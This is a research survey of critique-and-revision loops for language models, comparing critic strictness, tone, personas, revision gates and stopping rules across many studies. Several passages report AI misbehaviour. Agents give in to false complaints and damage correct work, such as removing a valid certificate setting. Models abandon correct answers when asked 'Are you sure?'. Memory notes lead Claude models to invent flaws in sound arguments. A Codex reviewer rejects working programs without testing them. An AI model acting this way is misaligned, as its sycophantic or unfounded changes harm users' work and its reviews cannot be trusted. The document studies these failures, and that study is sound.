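|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

So a strong model can be much stricter than its measured false alarms suggest, while the small Qwen model did object to sound proofs. The samples are small, and the people who sorted the objections also designed the method. Still, a team tuning a critic should read a sample of its supposed false alarms before making it less strict.

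### Six critics for cleaning data

Researchers at Meta tested critics of different strictness on a job where objections are harder to check. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a generator works on messy tables and a separate critic challenges its output for up to three rounds. In some tasks the generator has to find wrong cells, and in others it has to produce something new, such as a missing value or a cleaning workflow (a list of operations, such as standardising dates and then removing duplicates).

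The six critics ranged from an adversarial one, which had orders to challenge every claim, to one with minimal instructions. The table gives the change from a single model working without a critic, in points:

| Critic | Writing a workflow | Filling in missing values | Finding errors, MaTElDa | Finding errors, MMTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial wording removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
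| Fact-checking | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Constructive | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

All six critics improved error detection on MaTElDa, a set of real tables with inserted errors. But on MMTU, a broader test of table understanding, two of them made detection worse and one left it unchanged. On the two generation tasks, the critics made results worse in 10 of 12 cases.

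The ranking of the critics is much less certain than the overall pattern. The three largest gains on MaTElDa come from critics tested on only 20 tables, while the other three were tested on 100. The workflow score is also crude, since it measures the share of operations that name an existing column. The adversarial critic lowered this score by 13 to 16 points for three models. In a smaller test with Claude 4 Sonnet, the drop was 1.6 points, which is within the noise, and the cleaned tables were about as accurate as before.

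Part of the detection gain may come from better formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to gain 31 points on MaTElDa, but for most of the tables, the scoring program couldn't read the answers it gave without a critic. When Parmar and colleagues gave it clearer formatting instructions, nearly all the advantage disappeared. Claude's 27-point gain in the main detection test is more convincing. Voting over five independent attempts didn't help Claude, although the vote used less than half as many tokens as the critic.

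### What happens when the generator agrees with everything

The transcripts of the workflow task help explain the losses. The adversarial critic made 23.5 criticisms per task, compared with 2.9 for the fact-checking critic and 3.0 for the checklist. The generator accepted 95.3% of the adversarial critic's criticisms, and 51.9% of the operations it added during these exchanges addressed problems that weren't in the data.

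The generator in effect acted on the critic's false alarms without filtering them. As the inequality predicts, the damage was greatest where the first draft was good. The critic lowered the score by 6.3 points on tasks where the single model had scored at least 95%, and raised it by 3.2 points on tasks where that model had scored below 60%. The revised workflows covered about as many of the columns that needed cleaning as before, but also targeted more columns that needed none.

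A short list of objections can be just as harmful if the critic's test doesn't suit the task. One checklist item was whether a proposed value already appeared in the table. That check helps to catch invented values in some tasks, but a correct missing value may well appear nowhere else in the table. The check rejected 66.3% of valid answers, and the checklist critic had the worst result of the six on missing values.

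The damage from a wrong objection depends on the generator. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models as agents in Claude Code by giving them false complaints about work that was correct. In one case, someone blames a valid certificate setting for a website fault. The agent recognises that removing the setting would disable the site's secure connection and finds no replacement, but removes it anyway. The worst model damaged its work in 60% of runs. The test was harsh because the agents could never access the facts that would refute the complaint, and some complaints came with pressure from an authority. But the stronger models often did damage after finding evidence that supported the existing work, so recognising a weak objection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it.

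### A separate critic, code execution and a filter

Parmar and colleagues then looked for a critic that would help with workflows. They varied whether a separate critic checked the draft or the generator checked its own, and whether the checker could run Python code on the table. They also tried a generator with orders to act only on comments that cited specific evidence from the data. These are Claude's scores:

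| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (without code, no check; with code, it checks itself) | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| Separate adversarial critic | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| Separate adversarial critic, generator acts only on cited evidence | | 86.7 |

They conclude that the separate critic is essential but works only in combination with code. However, the score of 86.7 for a separate critic with code in their published two-by-two comparison comes from a system that also has the evidence filter. Without the filter, the score is 81.7, only 0.3 points above the single model. Code execution therefore removed the harm the critic had done, but a clear improvement over the single model appeared only with the filter. A self-checking model with code and the same filter might also have improved, but they did not test one.

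The filter made the loop more lenient without changing the critic. In an earlier test without code, it cut the share of comments the generator accepted from 95.3% to 60.3%, and the average workflow shrank from 13.3 to 9.4 operations. Qwen3 accepted only about 60% of comments even without a filter. It lost 11.4 points with the text-only critic and gained 2.4 once the critic could run code, though the test had only 47 tasks.

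Being able to run code doesn't ensure that a critic tests its objection. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 programs with permission to run them. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the working ones, by the labels from before the final correction. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, it rewrote the program and then ran only its own version. Those runs can show that the rewrite works, but not whether the original was broken.

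### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

Parmar and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting when a critic will help. Write $p_g$ for the share of items that the generator got right, $p_c$ for the critic's accuracy and $p_r$ for the chance of a successful repair. A critic should help when

$$(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r > p_g\,(1-p_c).$$

This is the earlier inequality with $s = p_c$, $f = 1-p_c$ and $d = 1$. It assumes that the critic flags right items at the same rate as it misses wrong ones, and that every false alarm the generator accepts does damage. The rule can't describe a change in strictness, because a stricter critic misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, and with a single accuracy figure both rates rise or fall together.

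The paper reports that the rule predicts the direction of the effect on all nine types of task where there was one. This is limited support, because the table behind it grades $p_c$ only as high or low, while the accuracy the rule requires varies widely between tasks. For error detection on MaTElDa, where $p_g$ is 0.19 and repair is nearly certain, any critic with an accuracy above 19% satisfies the rule. For deciding whether two records describe the same thing, where $p_g$ is 0.98, the critic needs more than 98%. The table grades $p_c$ as "high" for both tasks. For writing workflows, the assumed repair rate of 0.2 means the critic would need an accuracy of about 97%, so the rule predicts harm for almost any critic. At least five of the nine effects were also too small to distinguish from zero.

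Elsewhere the paper gives values for $p_c$, but they measure other things. For error detection, it uses the precision of the output after the critic has finished, which is part of the result the rule is supposed to predict. For workflows, it uses the share of added operations that had a basis in the data, 48.1%. This measures how often the critic's accepted suggestions were sound, but not how often the critic would flag a good operation or miss a bad one.

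It is still reasonable to follow the rule in practice and use a critic when there are many errors, when it can check its objections against the data, and when the repair is obvious. But to choose a threshold, a team needs to measure $s$ and $f$ separately.

### A critic that decides when to stop

NVIDIA's olympiad system shows why a very strict critic can be the right choice. Moshkov and colleagues compared the panel's rule of unanimous approval with laxer ones on 300 proofs, using their separate jury to decide which were right. The counts and accuracies below follow from their published rates:

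| Full-mark judgements required | Right proofs accepted (of 123) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 177) | False accepts | False rejects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 66% |
| 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 66% |
| 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 72% |

The top two rules are equally accurate overall, but one accepts 15 times as many wrong proofs as the other. Requiring 14 judgements instead of 16 accepts 27 more correct proofs but also 28 more wrong ones.

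A panel of judges can refuse four out of five correct proofs even if each judge is usually right. If each judge wrongly refused a correct proof 10% of the time, and the judges erred independently, at least one of 16 would refuse it 81% of the time. The observed rates come from a sample with many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so they may not hold for everything the system writes.

The system can tolerate so many false rejects because its pool keeps every proof, which makes $d$ close to zero. A rejected proof usually goes on to revision, and it can still be submitted if the panel never accepts anything. A false reject therefore mostly wastes time and tokens. A false accept ends the search on that problem with a wrong proof, and no later step writes a new one.

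In Meta's loop, by contrast, a false alarm is worse than a missed error. The generator changes its only copy of the work in response to every objection, so a false alarm can damage the work immediately, while a missed error leaves it no worse than it would be without a critic. A threshold that is sensible for NVIDIA's panel would therefore be a poor one for a critic whose comments are always followed. Both tasks may appear in the same system, where the critic can be strict about what it finally accepts while the generator follows only some of its comments.

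### Strictness pays more with more attempts

How strict an accepting critic should be also depends on how many attempts the budget allows. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a simple search, in which the generator makes $N$ independent attempts and submits one that the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. In the notation used here, the verifier accepts an attempt with probability

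$$g = A(1-f) + (1-A)(1-s),$$

and the search ends with a right answer with probability

$$\frac{A(1-f)}{g}\left(1-(1-g)^N\right).$$

The fraction is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and the term in large brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. More attempts raise that chance towards 100% but don't change the fraction, so the chance of success cannot exceed the fraction.

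Suppose a problem is hard enough that only 10% of attempts are right, and apply the rates from NVIDIA's three rules:

| Full-mark judgements required | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.9% | 16.5% | 61.8% |
| 14 of 16 | 4.1% | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| 12 of 16 | 6.9% | 22.5% | 23.2% |

With one attempt, the best choice is to submit it unchecked, which succeeds 10% of the time. With ten attempts, the laxest rule does best. With a hundred, requiring unanimity does almost three times as well as either alternative, because the laxer rules have usually accepted a wrong proof by then. This calculation assumes independent attempts, whereas NVIDIA's search ranks and revises proofs.

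Iyengar found a similar pattern in data from software agents that try to fix reported bugs. When an agent had one attempt, a verifier with a pass mark of 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent had no other fix to submit. A planning method based on the formula chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Even with 16 attempts, the strictest available pass mark was too strict.

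### Adding more judges

Extra judges make a panel stricter only if each can veto a draft. With a majority vote, they may make it more lenient. On a set of competition problems in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges were less often wrong together, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

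Vetoes help most when the judges miss different errors. One of NVIDIA's checkpoints, used alone, accepted eight wrong proofs in the audit. The second checkpoint on the panel vetoed six of them, while a third, more permissive checkpoint would have vetoed only two. All three checkpoints always gave full marks to the two proofs that the second one didn't veto, so no stricter rule for counting their judgements could have caught either. One of these proofs had only a minor formal flaw, but the other relied on a false claim about symmetry and reached a wrong answer.

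The system's own verifier and the outside jury shared another weakness in the contest itself. Both scored the system's submissions at roughly 32 points, but the official graders gave them 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to two problems on which both sets of models credited arguments that earned one point from the graders. When errors are shared like this, a different kind of check helps more than a higher threshold.

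### When the reader is a person

People can ignore a critic's comments, which protects the work from a critic that objects too much but can also make the critic useless. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI handled this problem with the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding system. The company accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool, which then catches no bugs.

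They judge a comment by its expected value. With $P$ as the chance that the comment is correct, it is worth making when

$$P\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-P)\,C_{\text{false}} > 0,$$

where the three costs are what a correct comment saves, what it takes a person to check it, and the further harm of a false alarm. Solving for $P$ gives the threshold:

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false}}}.$$

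If a missed bug would waste two hours later, a comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another twenty, the reviewer should comment when it is more than 21% sure. A comment about a typo that would waste only five minutes isn't worth making, even if it is certainly right. The right strictness therefore differs between comments in the same review. Trębacz and colleagues also let developers adjust strictness through written instructions, from reporting only the most serious and certain problems to reporting as much as possible.

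They say the checks used to train a code-writing model, unlike those whose warnings developers read, can be over-sensitive, because the priority in training is to catch as many errors as possible. They warn that using one verifier for both jobs could fail at both, since a model trained to pass an over-sensitive check may learn to write overcautious code.

Besides moving the threshold, it also helped to give the reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code. This access caught more serious problems and produced fewer false alarms. Anthropic's sceptical evaluator had a similar advantage because it could try out the application it was criticising.

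In use, developers changed the code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. This suggests that the comments weren't mostly noise, but it doesn't show how many were correct. Developers often made the changes with Codex's help, and models can accept wrong comments. The generator in Meta's study accepted nearly every comment from a critic whose suggestions were wrong about half the time.

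OpenAI had met the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to find bugs in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and then to compare critiques of the results. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the inserted bug, and the more likely it was to contain a trivial complaint or an invented problem. Their remedy was to generate a range of critiques and pick the one with the highest value of

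$$\text{quality score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer, stricter critiques, so the researchers could adjust the critic without retraining it. They did not know which setting would be best for people who use critiques to rate a model's answers, because finding out would have required separate data collection and training for each setting. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of $\lambda$. They caught about as many bugs as the model and let through fewer invented ones, mostly by deleting comments.

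## Do the critic's persona, tone and wording matter?

A developer who wants a stricter critic often gives it a persona, such as a ruthless reviewer. The persona changes how the critic words its comments, and usually also what it comments on. On the pencil problem, a ruthless reviewer might call 158 an embarrassing mistake where a gentle one suggests checking the product again, and both comments point to the same fault. But the ruthless reviewer may also attack a correct answer of 78, because it was told to attack. A test of wording alone has to keep the content of the criticism the same.

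Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, ran such a test on translation. Seven open-weight models translated sentences from the British and German parliamentary records in six language directions, and also scored and commented on the translations. A separate copy of gpt-oss-20b, one of the seven, rewrote 29,400 of the comments in different styles, with instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The model that produced the original translation then revised it separately with each version of the comment.

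In one case, the German said that heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation said that it kills more than any other single factor. The critique with little detail gave the score (75 out of 100), named the two wrong phrases and asked for a revision. The critique with full detail also described what the translation got right, quoted the German and justified the score.

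These are average scores out of 100 from xCOMET, a program that predicts translation quality:

| What the translator received | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| Original translation, unrevised | 83.46 |
| Comment as first written | 82.13 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |
| Labelled fields | 83.69 |
| One plain paragraph | 83.43 |
| Little detail | 83.30 |
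| Full detail | 80.67 |

Praise and harshness led to scores that differed by only 0.1 points. Both were about 1.7 points below the neutral tone, which might suggest that emotional wording distracts the translator. However, rewriting the critiques to change their tone also changed some of their content. In a check of 84 rewrites, only 7 of the 12 negative ones preserved the original criticism by a strict standard, compared with 70 of the 84 overall. One negative rewrite turned a minor remark about a translation that had scored 95 into a generally unfavourable verdict. Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of tone only with xCOMET, and they call the evidence for it weak.

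### How much detail to pass on

The effect of detail was more consistent. Comments with little detail led to higher scores than those with full detail in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction, by 2.63 points on average (95% interval 2.26 to 3.05), and the result held on a different quality metric. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for length, so length alone doesn't seem to explain it.

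Even so, the short comments mostly avoided damage, since the revised translations scored about the same as the originals. On a smaller sample, a second pass with no feedback gained 0.4 points. Rewriting the comments also did some harm. On the same examples, translations revised with a rewrite that stayed close to the comment's original wording scored 1.9 points lower than those revised with the untouched comment. In a further test with three of the translators, translations scored 79.4 with either these near-copies or the short comments, and 81.9 with the untouched comments. Shortening showed no advantage in that test, so a developer shouldn't add a separate model just to shorten the critic's comments. Asking the critic for brief comments in the first place gave scores 1.2 points higher than asking for long ones, though its judgements may have changed too.

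Other tasks may need more detail. A translator can act on "this phrase is wrong", but someone repairing a program may need to know where the fault is and what causes it. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a trained critic commented on web pages that another model then repaired. The repaired pages scored 38.5 on average after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that length caused the difference, since the lengths weren't assigned at random. But one of its examples suggests how detail could help. On a page for voting in a poll, the critic traced a failure to a missing identifier that stopped the vote from updating, and the repair passed the check.

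### Instructions to keep or change an answer

Zhang compared five wordings of a revision instruction on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions. Eleven models revised the same first answers under each wording. The neutral instruction told the model to check its answer quickly and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, one more forcefully than the other, and two pressed it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

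All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. That can happen even if the wording doesn't affect the model's judgement. If 85% of the first answers are right, switching an extra 10% of answers at random changes 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong and only 1.5% from wrong to right, a loss of 7 points.

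The instructions to keep the answer also did worse than the neutral one, which is odd because a model that obeyed them completely would lose nothing. Zhang gives no margins of error for the five averages, so the ranking of the milder instructions may not be reliable.

### "Are you sure?"

The shortest possible criticism is a question that contains no information about the fault. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tried five such challenges on ten models of the time and seven classification tasks, in 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. The results differed by challenge:

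| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| "I don't think so", from a user claiming a doctorate in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

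Laban and colleagues conclude that authoritative personas are effective. But in the table's closest comparison, "I don't think so" with and without the doctorate, the models changed fewer answers with the doctorate. The larger difference is between challenges that only ask a question and those that say the answer is wrong, which adds a little content to the challenge.

Newer models vary widely in how they respond. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked several models "Are you sure?" after they had answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 right answers to 132. It corrected ten wrong answers and changed nine right ones to wrong, a harm rate of 7%. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, correcting six but changing 72 right ones to wrong, a harm rate of 54%.

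Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 conversations with eleven frontier models and compared each conversation with a version that left out the challenge. The ranking of models by how much they gave way to a challenge asserting the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking for a challenge that only expressed doubt. A team that tests its generator with "Are you sure?" therefore learns little about how the generator will respond to a critic that says "the answer is no".

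Models also differ in which tone sways them most. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model abandoned more right answers after plain doubt than after an appeal to authority or emotion, while a Llama model gave way most to the emotional appeal. When challenged, both models switched to a wrong answer in more than 40% of the cases where they had been right, but they corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that empty challenges make models abandon correct answers without correcting wrong ones.

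An incorrect challenge can do more harm when it comes with a reasoned argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models incorrect suggestions in three forms. Performance fell by 34% when the suggestion included a mistaken justification that a model had actually written, and by 11% and 7% in the other two forms. The apparent source can also matter. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven frontier models abandoned right answers more often when a counter-argument was labelled as their own. Even so, the model receiving an argument mattered more than the model that wrote it. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in prose, where some models followed a larger critic's advice less faithfully than a smaller one's.

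### Vague and targeted requests over twelve turns

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had four models revise their work eleven times, with the same request each time. The vague requests were to improve the draft, make it better or refine it. The targeted ones named a goal that suited the task. There were 50 tasks in each of three domains:

- For scientific ideas, a request for novelty raised originality in the early turns but made the ideas less feasible. A request for practicality brought Claude Sonnet 4's ideas close to full marks for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn.
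- For code, neither kind of request preserved correctness. Pass rates were highest on the first turn, at up to 90% for Claude, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague requests, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.
- For mathematics, asking for more detail on each step did best by far. Llama-3.1-8B ended with 82% of its answers right under that request, compared with 44% for "make it better", 34% for "improve it", about 22% for a request to try a different method and about 16% for "refine it".

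From the second turn on, the models received only their latest output, without the original task. This could explain much of the collapse in code, because a model without the requirements may remove something the tests depend on. Madaan and colleagues, whose models still had the task, also found that specific feedback worked better than vague feedback, but they saw no similar collapse.

The result in mathematics needs confirmation too. Llama got only 6.9% of these difficult problems right on the first turn, so it is surprising that a model of its size could reach 82% by elaborating on solutions to problems it could no longer see. Gemini, which marked the answers, may have scored long, detailed solutions too highly. Javaji and colleagues also print two versions of the vague requests, one describing the draft as good and the other as something that could be better, so it isn't clear which tone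 the models received. In any case, "elaborate on each step" and "improve it" differ mainly in the change requested, so comparing their results is weak evidence about tone.

### A tutor and a student

Some loops assign personas to both sides. Özdemir and Oztop (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction*, had two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model work on 100 programming problems. The student wrote a program, and the tutor listed its strengths and faults, explained how to improve it and gave a verdict. The loop stopped when the tutor judged the program correct. The scores are the average share of test cases passed, with the first-draft scores worked out from the published gains:

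| Method | First draft | Final program | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, two rounds | 29.9% | 27.6% | 15,286 |
| Two reviewers and a lead reviewer | 30.9% | 30.1% | 7,320 |
| Tutor and student, up to one round | 30.8% | 31.1% | 2,491 |
| Tutor and student, up to two rounds | 30.8% | 31.6% | 5,277 |
| Tutor and student, up to three rounds | 30.8% | 31.2% | 9,622 |

The best version gained 0.8 points over its own first draft, well within the reported spread of 2.3 points, so there is very little improvement to attribute to the personas or the extra calls. The system finished 4.0 points ahead of Self-Refine, but 0.9 of those points came from better first drafts and 2.3 came from Self-Refine making its programs worse. The tutor can stop the loop, which keeps the student from rewriting a program the tutor has approved. This may account for much of the rest of the lead, and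 for the lower token use.

The prompts also barely described the personas. Neither contains the word "tutor" or "student". One describes the model as a coder, and the other as an expert in coding whose job is to find all the issues. Özdemir and Oztop did not run the same loop without these descriptions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they helped.

### A remembered request for rigour

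A request for harsh criticism can affect work the user never meant it to cover. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied models that save notes about a user and read them in later sessions. In one set of conversations, the user described a setback caused by lenient feedback and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model wrote a note, and in a new session it reviewed 40 arguments that two model judges had both rated as sound.

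Without notes, the five Claude models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of these arguments. With notes, the rate rose to 65% for Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6's rate changed only slightly. In one example, a student asked for strictness after lenient marking had hidden the gaps in their work and their grades had collapsed. Opus 4.7 saved a note that put rigour above reassurance. It later reviewed a business argument for serving both existing and new customers instead of choosing between them. Without a note, it did not claim a flaw in any of ten reviews, and it praised the argument for rejecting a false choice. With each of ten notes, it claimed a flaw, and in one review it called that rejection a straw man.

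Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. After a user asked for comfort, Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%.

The rigour notes changed more than the tone of these reviews. At least 90% of them contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so the model had in effect received a new instruction about what to object to. With the notes, the critic flagged a larger share of correct work. Liang and colleagues tested the notes only on good work, so it is unknown whether they also helped the models catch more real errors. A team that wants a strict critic for one job should put the request in that job's prompt and keep it out of the critic's memory.

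### What remains when the content is fixed

A critic's persona has little effect when the critic's findings stay roughly the same. Harsh and kind translation feedback differed by 0.1 points, and the 1.7-point advantage of a neutral tone may partly reflect changes in content. Even the adversarial data-cleaning critic of Parmar and colleagues scored within 3.4 points of a version without the adversarial wording. But an instruction that changes what the critic looks for, as the rigour notes did, can make a critic that almost never condemns sound work condemn it half the time.

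These results come from different tasks and use different measures, so they can't show what share of a persona's effect is due to wording. To find out, a harsh critic ($H$) and a neutral one ($N$) could review the same drafts, and an editor could put each set of findings into both tones. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the quality of the revision when critic $i$ supplies the findings and the comment has tone $j$. The full effect of the harsh persona is then

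$$Q_{HH} - Q_{NN} = (Q_{HN} - Q_{NN}) + (Q_{HH} - Q_{HN}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of what the harsh critic finds, and the second is the effect of how it words those findings. None of these studies measured both. A test of both would need current models, a mixture of right and wrong drafts, and graders who don't know which comment led to which revision. Every comment should also pass through the editor, including those that keep their original tone, because in the translation study rewriting alone lowered quality by more than any difference between tones.

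## How many rounds, and which draft to keep?

A critique-and-revision loop needs rules for whether to revise the first draft, when to stop revising, and which draft to return. Many loops cover all three by revising until the critic approves a draft, then returning that draft. This works when the critic is a reliable test that a program either passes or fails. With a less reliable critic, the loop can stop at a flawed draft or keep revising a good one.

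A critic that approves drafts too readily ends the loop before it has corrected much. *ATLAS* ran Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HLE-Verified, a vetted version of Humanity's Last Exam. A single attempt scored 48%. Self-Refine scored 53% when it stopped at the critic's first approval, and 58% when it ignored approvals and used all its rounds. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping at the first approval gave 82.8%, slightly below a single attempt, while continuing gave 85.4%. The gaps are small, and continuing requires more calls.

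If the critic never accepts a draft, the loop always runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns the last draft. This did no harm in most of these tests, but it does a lot of harm when revision often makes correct drafts wrong.

### Whether to begin

For some tasks, the best policy is never to revise. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, people and models reconsidered their answers on three tasks. On one of them, rating film reviews, people improved by 17.8% on average, while every model got worse, by 5% to 29%.

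When revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a small classifier called a gate can use the first answer to determine whether to request a revision. Zhang tested gates in the study of 29 open-weight models, training them on examples in which revision had helped or hurt. The gates used signals such as the model's confidence and whether a program could read its answer. A gate has to predict the effect of revision, not just whether the first answer is wrong, because a wrong answer may stay wrong after revision.

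| Model and benchmark | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. If all three accuracies cover the same questions, revision must have repaired at least 5.2% of all answers and spoiled at least 13.7%, so the gate had many good and bad revisions to tell apart. In the last row, accuracy with the gate was the same as for the first answers, apparently because the gate blocked nearly every revision. Accepting them all would have added almost 28 points. In the Llama row, revision supplied nearly all of the improvement and the gate added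 0.6 points. A gate therefore has to beat both keeping every first answer and accepting every revision, since a comparison with the first answers alone would credit it with gains that came from revision.

Zhang also chose one policy for each of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark: keep the first answer, always revise, or use the gate. The chosen policy still scored lower than the first answers in 10 of them. Zhang calls the results for gates and chosen policies exploratory. The surviving records don't link every gate to its training run. Some earlier versions of the training program also tuned the gate's threshold on a validation set that may have supplied the reported score, which would make the 86.0% too optimistic.

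A simpler gate is to revise only drafts that fall below a quality threshold. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends this because experts saw less need for further work on the responses they rated higher. That finding is almost true by definition, the correlation was modest (−0.33), and it doesn't show that revision would have improved the low-rated responses.

### When another round is worth its cost

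Once a loop has started, it should continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, turn this into a rule with a single threshold. Their loop scores each draft from 0 to 1 and always keeps the best one. Let $x$ be the best score so far, $X'$ the score of the next draft, $v$ the value of a perfect score and $c$ the cost of a round. One more round pays for itself if

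$$v\,\mathbb{E}[\max(x, X') - x] > c.$$

The maximum appears because the loop discards a draft that scores worse than the best one.

Suppose a perfect score is worth \$1 and a round costs 5 cents. Suppose also that a revision has a 40% chance of closing half of the gap to a perfect score, and otherwise makes the draft worse. If the current score is $x$, the expected improvement is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times (1-x) = 0.2(1-x)$. At a score of 0.40, a round is worth 12 cents, so the loop continues. If the revision succeeds, the score rises to 0.70 and the next round is worth 6 cents, still more than it costs. Another success raises the score to 0.85, where a round is worth 3 cents, so the loop stops. The threshold is 0.75, where a round is worth exactly 5 cents.

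Hammar and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a round that isn't worth running for its own expected improvement isn't worth running for the sake of later rounds either. The expected improvement must shrink as the score rises, and a better current draft must never lead to a worse next score. Since the loop keeps its best draft, the score can't fall back below the threshold, and no later round is worth more than the one just rejected. The same threshold therefore applies in every round, up to the last one allowed.

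They tested the rule on programming tasks, scoring the code on whether it passed its tests and how much time and memory it used. They estimated the typical improvement from 50 tasks and tried the rule on 50 others, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and small models from Google and OpenAI. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while every round added between a quarter of a cent and one cent to the cost. The threshold rule achieved the highest value after costs for all three models and all four settings of $v$. The best fixed number of rounds changed with $v$. For example, if a perfect program is worth only one cent, a round with Haiku can never be worth its cost.

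The rule ignores how many rounds have already failed. In the example, a loop stuck at 0.70 would continue after three failures in a row, because the expected gain is still 6 cents. But three failures suggest this task is harder than average, so a rule that took the history into account might stop sooner. The method also needs a score that reflects real quality, and in this example running the code provided one.

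*SEPAL* (2026) tested a system in which several models revise their answers after criticism, and most of the accuracy gain came in the first round. That round raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%, with 6.5% of all answers changing from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. Three more rounds added only 0.4 points, bringing those totals to 7.8% and 4.1%. The best stopping point also depended on the task. Between the first round and the fourth, the gain on BoolQ grew from 5.7 to 6.9 points, while the gain on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, shrank from 4.0 to 3.3.

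A small gain in the first round is still not a safe reason to stop. In *GameAnything* (2026), where coding agents built video games, two agents that gained little at first were 14.8 and 7.6 points above their starting scores after three rounds. The study also compared paying for extra rounds with paying for a better model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 59.1 points after three rounds at \$1.72 per game, about the same score and price as Claude Sonnet 5.5 without revision. Revision was a poor use of money for Qwen3.8-Flash, which reached 50.0 points at \$1.90 per game, while DeepSeek's unrevised games scored 51.4 at \$0.26.

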